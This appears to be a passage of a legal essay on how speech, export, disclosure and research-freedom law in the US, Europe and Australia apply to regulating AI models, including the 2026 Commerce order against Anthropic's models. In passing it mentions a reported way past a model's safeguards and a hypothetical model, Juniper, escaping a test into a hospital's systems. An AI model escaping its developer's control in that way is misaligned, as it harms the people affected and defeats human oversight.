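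Issuing rules can also be slow. An agency that wants to issue a major rule may have to wait up to 90 days for a White House review, take public comments for a month or two, and then wait up to 90 days for a second review. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take over six months. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from many of these requirements. An exemption would let the agency update its tests as models change, but companies would lose their chance to object to unclear standards before the agency applied them.

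The Constitution also forbids the government to take away a person's property without fair procedure. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia was going to suspend an uninsured clergyman's driving licence after a child rode her bicycle into the side of his car. State officials refused to consider whether he was at fault, and the Supreme Court held that they had to do so before suspending the licence. Mark and Scher infer that an agency would normally have to hear from a developer before revoking its licence. In an emergency, the government can act first, and in 1908 the Court let Chicago seize food that the city considered rotten and hear the owner afterwards.

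A developer that has never held a licence has a weaker claim, because it has no licence to lose. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that licences should expire unless the agency renews them. That would make the agency's work easier, but it would recreate a problem from *Lakewood*, since a company that must keep seeking the agency's approval has a reason to avoid criticising it.

### Export licences for weights

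The US government already requires licences to export many technologies. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have also required them for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't apply to published weights or to closed models no more powerful than the best open ones.

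A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world. This distinction makes little sense as a security measure, but it kept the government from requiring a licence to publish. Export rules have long exempted published information, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption to First Amendment values. The exemption also has a practical basis, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Export controls therefore work only at the right chokepoints.

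The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying. For a year, no export rule specifically covered weights.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

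A week later, Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it.

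Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company about a way to get past Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This is the company's own account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

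The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company about a new licence requirement. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

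Neither provision clearly covers what Anthropic was doing, because its customers send questions to a model and never receive the weights. According to the Harvard essay, this probably does not count as an export. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a "release" unless the technology is actually revealed. Its rules also let companies share object code with foreigners in the United States, even though an expert might work out the source code from it.

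The government's best reply is that foreign rivals could distil the models by training their own on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the legal authority as "plausible" but the facts as unclear. Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that individual answers could count as controlled technology, since users certainly receive those. Treating answers this way would make the order easier to defend as an export control but harder to defend under the First Amendment, because the government would be licensing the information people read.

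### Was it a licensing system?

Lawyers soon described the voluntary reviews and the June letter as parts of one system. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) called the review "not-so 'voluntary'" because the threat of immediate export controls backed it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration still hadn't published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

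The June letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence, though one could call it a product recall because both models were already on sale. Other developers now know that they could receive a similar letter. Cooperating with the government doesn't guarantee that they will avoid one. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards.

If *Freedman* and *Lakewood* applied to the June order, it would be hard to defend. The letter set no standard that a model had to meet, so Anthropic couldn't know how to satisfy the department, and a judge would have had little to measure the decision against. The requirement also had no expiry date and was to last until the department revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It lasted 18 days, which is short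 by the standards of litigation, but only because officials chose to end it. The department generally allows itself up to 90 days to decide on an export licence, whereas in 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court after seizing pictures they considered obscene.

The department left Anthropic to apply for permission without going to court itself, so the burden was on the company. Court review would also have been difficult, because Congress exempted these export controls from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, as the statute's text on GovInfo shows. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, but someone has to bring them, and Anthropic complied instead. Legion LegalTech, a technology startup, sued later that month with both statutory and constitutional claims, according to Lawfare. The government could argue that lifting the controls left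 the judge nothing to decide, as it did with the couple whose invention it had kept secret.

The government's strongest defence is that these safeguards didn't apply, because it was worried about a model's ability to find flaws in software, which has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, and because courts give officials more latitude in an emergency. That would be a good defence of an order limited to Fable's hacking abilities, but this order stopped people from using the models for anything, including writing. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access. Under *Lakewood*, a power to switch off a widely used writing tool without stating a standard seems much more closely connected to expression than a building permit is.

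The government's motive was also a concern, because Anthropic was suing the administration at the time over its treatment as a military supplier. No public evidence shows that the Commerce Department was retaliating. But in *Lakewood* the Court objected to unlimited discretion partly because it makes improper motives so hard to detect. Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Cato Institute, 2026) similarly argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression.

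Some critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said the government should be able to do this through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". War on the Rocks published a proposal for a statutory agency to review the security of AI models.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to create such a process, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

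Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

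Each proposal would help with the problem of agency authority, since Congress would be granting the power explicitly. The First Amendment problem depends on details such as deadlines, appeals and what happens when an agency does nothing. If a developer needs approval, an agency can keep a model off the market by never answering, whereas if the agency can only block a release, the developer can go ahead until officials act and give their reasons. A power to block is easier to reconcile with *Freedman* but riskier if the agency is slow, because nobody can recall published weights.

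Lawmakers could make an approval requirement legally safer by treating a model as approved if the agency misses its deadline, or by requiring the agency to ask a court for more time. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would raise much the same questions as a cap on computing power.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

A disclosure law is usually not a prior restraint, because a developer that only has to publish information doesn't need to wait for an official's approval. But such a law makes the developer speak, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech.

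Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a court may apply any of three tests to these laws. Strict scrutiny is the default, because a law that dictates what someone must say is content-based. If the disclosure counts as commercial speech, usually speech connected with selling something, a court may use the milder test from *Central Hudson* (1980). That test requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest without being more extensive than necessary.

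The easiest test for the government to meet when it requires disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those possible costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

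Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices about abortion that California required from pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit has since blocked warnings about the cancer risks of acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked food, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about them. Yet in 2019 it upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones despite a similar disagreement. A consistent rule is hard to find in these decisions. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that make a company criticise its own product than of those that explain how the product works.

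### xAI v. Bonta

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that offers generative AI in the state must post a high-level summary of its training data, covering where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or computer-generated data.

xAI sued, arguing that the law forced it to speak and also took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

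Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products they might use. xAI had cited a legislative report to argue that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal answered that the cited passage came from a supporter's testimony and that the law doesn't require companies to discuss bias. xAI's complaint about Colorado's law was different, because that law dealt with discrimination directly.

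The judge seemed inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he didn't apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has mostly used that test to correct misleading advertisements, and he thought this case was too different. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and decided it was too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The decision is therefore a weaker precedent for AI transparency than the result suggests.

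xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Its page on the case lists the briefing as still under way. The appeals court could uphold Bernal's refusal without settling which test applies, but if it does choose a test, that choice will affect every AI disclosure law in the western states.

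### Safety reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish their frameworks for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties are harder to classify than a duty to list data sources, because some of them call for judgement.

A framework mostly describes what the company already does. Requiring the company to disclose it should be fairly safe, since the Ninth Circuit suggested in 2024 that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. An incident report is also mainly factual. If Juniper escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers, its makers can report what happened without taking a side in any debate.

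Risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to give opinions, even though the reports would go to the state and not the public. FIRE (2025) raised a related objection to the regular risk reports that an early Texas bill would have required from AI developers, at least where the reports concerned a model's expressive output.

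SB 53 also requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Assessing whether a model might give expert help to someone making a biological weapon is partly about what the model tells people. Assessing whether it might escape its developer's control is more like a crash test. California has a reasonable answer to the comparison with the child-safety law, because the risks in SB 53 are mass deaths and enormous damage, and a company can decide whether a model could cause them without judging which ideas are harmful. The state also doesn't dictate the conclusion. A developer that honestly believes its model is harmless can say so, whereas a seller who had to post a cancer warning could not say that about its product.

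Safety reports have a weaker connection to commerce than the training-data summaries in *xAI v. Bonta*. Those summaries may help a customer choose between two chatbots, but safety reports concern catastrophes that would mostly hurt people who never bought either. A developer could therefore argue that the reports are not commercial speech and that a law requiring them must face strict scrutiny. California could reply that a hospital choosing a model would want to know whether the model might escape its developer's control.

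New York may find it easier than California to require the same safety report, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in New York. The Second Circuit has applied *Zauderer* well beyond misleading advertisements, to labels about the mercury in lamps and to calorie counts on restaurant menus. This difference between the states could last until the Supreme Court decides how far *Zauderer* extends.

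## How does the answer change outside the United States?

In many other legal systems, it matters less than in the United States whether code, weights or a training run counts as speech. An American company that convinces a court that its work is speech can move its case from the test that is easiest for the government to pass to the one that is hardest. Courts in Europe and Canada mostly ask whether a restriction on basic rights is proportionate, meaning that the government has a good enough aim and restricts people no more than that aim justifies. In Europe, a milder form of this test also applies to restrictions on property and business, so a developer that loses the argument about speech can still make the government justify its rule.

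### A training cap under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the European Union. People who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, but its second paragraph lists the reasons for which governments may restrict it. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society".

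Article 10 covers so much that cases seldom turn out to fall outside it. It protects companies, entertainment that carries no particular message, and some conduct, such as hanging dirty laundry on the railings of Hungary's parliament. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to demonstrate a satellite dish by receiving Soviet television. The Swiss government argued that the company cared about selling dishes, not about the programmes. The Court applied Article 10 anyway, because restricting the means of receiving information also restricts the information.

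If Switzerland banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and Juniper's makers wanted to train their next model in Zurich, they could probably rely on *Autronic* to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, applied. A company training a weather model might have to rely on its property rights instead.

**A basis in law.** The law must let people foresee the consequences of what they do, and the Court expects businesses to take legal advice. A statute that set the limit as a number would easily meet this test. A minister's power to stop any run he thought dangerous would be much more doubtful. In 2020 the Court faulted Russia for giving prosecutors unlimited discretion to issue warnings under its laws against extremism. The American order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also set no standard, so it would have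 had the same weakness.

Under the Convention, a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim from an exhaustive list that includes national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. Preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons would qualify, but helping Swiss AI companies catch up with foreign rivals would not.

The **necessity** step decides most cases. The government must show a "pressing social need", which the European Court of Human Rights places somewhere between indispensable and merely useful. It must also show that no milder measure would achieve the same end. Juniper's makers would suggest safety tests and better security as milder measures.

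This resembles strict scrutiny, except that the Court leaves national authorities some latitude, called a margin of appreciation. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a complete ban on political advertising on British television and radio by nine votes to eight. An American court would almost certainly have struck down that ban. The European Court gave weight to how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban, and said that the more convincing the general case for a rule is, the less its effect on one applicant matters.

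The Swiss cap would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld if the legislature had heard evidence about large models and explained why milder rules weren't enough. The Court also considers what other European countries do, which would count against Switzerland, because the EU allows training runs of this size and imposes extra duties on the developers. Switzerland would need to show why those duties weren't enough, perhaps because some dangers arise before release.

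Proportionality gives judges so much to weigh that companies can't easily predict the result. Its defenders can answer that American judges weigh much the same things when they decide whether a file is functional, and that it is better to weigh them openly.

### Freedom of scientific research

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions science, unlike the First Amendment. Article 13 says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

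Despite its wording, Article 13 can be limited, unlike freedom of thought, which is absolute. The Charter allows limits on its rights if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate. According to the Charter's official explanations, governments may limit research for the reasons listed in Article 10 of the Convention.

A law can violate Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights even if it doesn't single out any idea. In 2017 Hungary required foreign universities to also teach in their home countries and to be backed by a treaty, which led the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules violated academic freedom.

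More than 170 countries have also joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The member countries promise in Article 15 to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research" and recognise everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. Article 4 allows only limits that have a basis in law, are compatible with the nature of these rights, and serve solely to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".

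The UN committee that monitors this treaty said in 2020 that limits on research must be proportionate. It also endorsed the precautionary principle, under which a government should act against a risk of unacceptable harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. That principle would help a government use forecasts to defend a cap on AI training, although the committee warned against using it to block scientific progress.

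Training a commercial model may not count as scientific research. A university that trains a large model to study how its abilities develop has a strong claim to be doing research, while a company building a product has a weaker one, even if both run identical calculations. The EU's legislators addressed this by giving more weight to the developer's purpose and the model's release than to the calculations.

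### How the EU AI Act treats research

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems and models that people develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this wording is still in the law. A second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

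The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both exclusions and the main rules for models unchanged. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

For Juniper, the results would be roughly these:

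| What someone does | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The engineer publishes a theorem about faster training | No duties |
| A university trains a model solely for research | Excluded |
| The company tests Juniper in its laboratory before release | Excluded |
| The company tries out an unreleased hiring system on real applicants | Not excluded |
| The company offers Juniper to customers in the EU | Duties for general-purpose models |
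| An employer uses Juniper to infer its workers' emotions | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

The EU AI Act's outright prohibitions apply to practices, so studying how a banned system would work does not violate them. The banned practices include reading workers' emotions, some kinds of social scoring, and using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

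The July amendments added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if it hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The EU bans begin with sale or use, whereas Britain's offence applies even to someone who only makes a tool for abuse images. The amendments state that developers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images.

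These bans cover much of the same ground as Minnesota's nudification law but avoid its main weaknesses. They take consent into account, use a narrower list of intimate body parts, and don't penalize a company that has taken reasonable precautions just because one user got past them. Minnesota's lawyers argued that their law regulated a tool's function, whereas the European Union calls its bans "justified interferences with the freedom of expression" and explains why they are proportionate. The EU's defense is more candid, since both laws depend on what a picture shows. But its standard for precautions, "reasonable and adequate," is vague, and developers will have to wait for decisions to learn what it requires.

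### Does the Act regulate only applications?

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models as well as uses of AI. Legislators added the rules for these models while negotiating over the European Commission's first proposal, from 2021, which sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. The common claim that the EU regulates only uses of AI was a fair description of that proposal but is no longer accurate.

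Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright, regardless of how customers use it. Openly released models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Juniper's training run took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its makers would have these duties unless they persuaded the Commission that Juniper was an exception.

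Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The line between research and release is less clear for these models than the exclusions suggest. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. That fits the exclusion for research before release only if the duty depends on the company's plan to put the model on the market. A company that trained a very large model only for internal use might have no such duties, although someone could still steal the model.

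### Australia's controls on cryptography

Australia came closer to regulating knowledge. Its Defence Trade Controls Act of 2012 made it a crime to supply certain technology to anyone abroad without a permit. The government's list of controlled technology included know-how as well as equipment, and it covered most modern encryption.

In *Paranoid defence controls could criminalise teaching encryption* (The Conversation, 2015), the mathematician Daniel Mathews described the consequences of Australia's export control offences about a year before they were due to take effect. The control list covered RSA encryption with keys longer than 512 bits, at a time when engineers were debating whether to use 2,048 or 4,096. The defence department had suggested that merely explaining an algorithm could count as supplying it. A professor who emailed an idea about encryption to an American colleague, or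 put a lecture about it online, might therefore risk up to ten years in prison.

Australia's law already exempted public information, basic scientific research, purely spoken communication, and some material that researchers were preparing to publish, so a lecturer could teach RSA from a textbook without legal risk. Researchers were at risk when they shared new work with a practical purpose, which the official definition of basic research excluded. Even then, Australia controlled who received the knowledge, not who could have it or think about it.

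The IACR's *Response to Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act* (2015), a petition from the international association of cryptologists, asked for clear exemptions for research and education. Its 234 signatories from the association included Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, and Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the American export rules in court in the 1990s. A similar challenge would have been harder in Australia, which has no national bill of rights. Its constitution protects only communication about politics and government, which usually excludes a lecture on prime numbers.

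Nine years later, parliament gave the researchers much of what they wanted. The Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024) removed technology produced through "fundamental research" from the controls. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that this covers both basic and applied research if the researchers intend to make the results public and no security restrictions apply. The Act also created new offences, so supplying controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia can now be a crime.

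The research exception applies to technology but not to software. A cryptographer in Sydney may therefore be free to send a foreign colleague her unpublished method but need a permit, or another exemption, to send the program that carries it out. Bernstein had a similar problem with his source code. Research that a company intends to keep secret also remains controlled.

### Turnbull and the laws of mathematics

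In July 2017 Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, announced plans to make technology companies help police read encrypted messages. A journalist asked whether the laws of mathematics would trump the laws of Australia. Turnbull replied that the laws of mathematics were "very commendable", but that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia" (transcript, *Press Conference with the Attorney-General*, 2017).

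This answer was partly right, because parliament can tell a company what it may sell, though people have mocked it ever since. The attorney-general, George Brandis, pointed out at the same event that the law had long obliged citizens and companies to help investigators. Australia could have required messaging services to keep copies of their users' keys, and fined those that refused.

Turnbull was wrong about what such a law could achieve. He denied that he wanted a back door, and when reporters asked how companies should provide access, he said, "That's a matter for them." But with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys. The mathematics blog The Aperiodical explained that this makes it practically impossible for the company to read the messages. Parliament could order the company to build a different, less secure product, but it couldn't give the company access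 to messages in the existing one. The journalist had also suggested that users would move to decentralised systems, and Turnbull admitted that he had no quick fix for criminals who used their own encryption.

Australia's parliament accepted some of this when it passed the law in December 2018. Agencies can order companies to help them, but they can't make a company build a systemic weakness into its product, including a new ability to decrypt messages.

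The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result through proportionality. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user challenged a Russian law that required messaging services to decrypt messages for the security services. The judges accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, such as preventing crime. But they found that Telegram could not decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening encryption for all its users, and held that the requirement was disproportionate and violated the right to private life.
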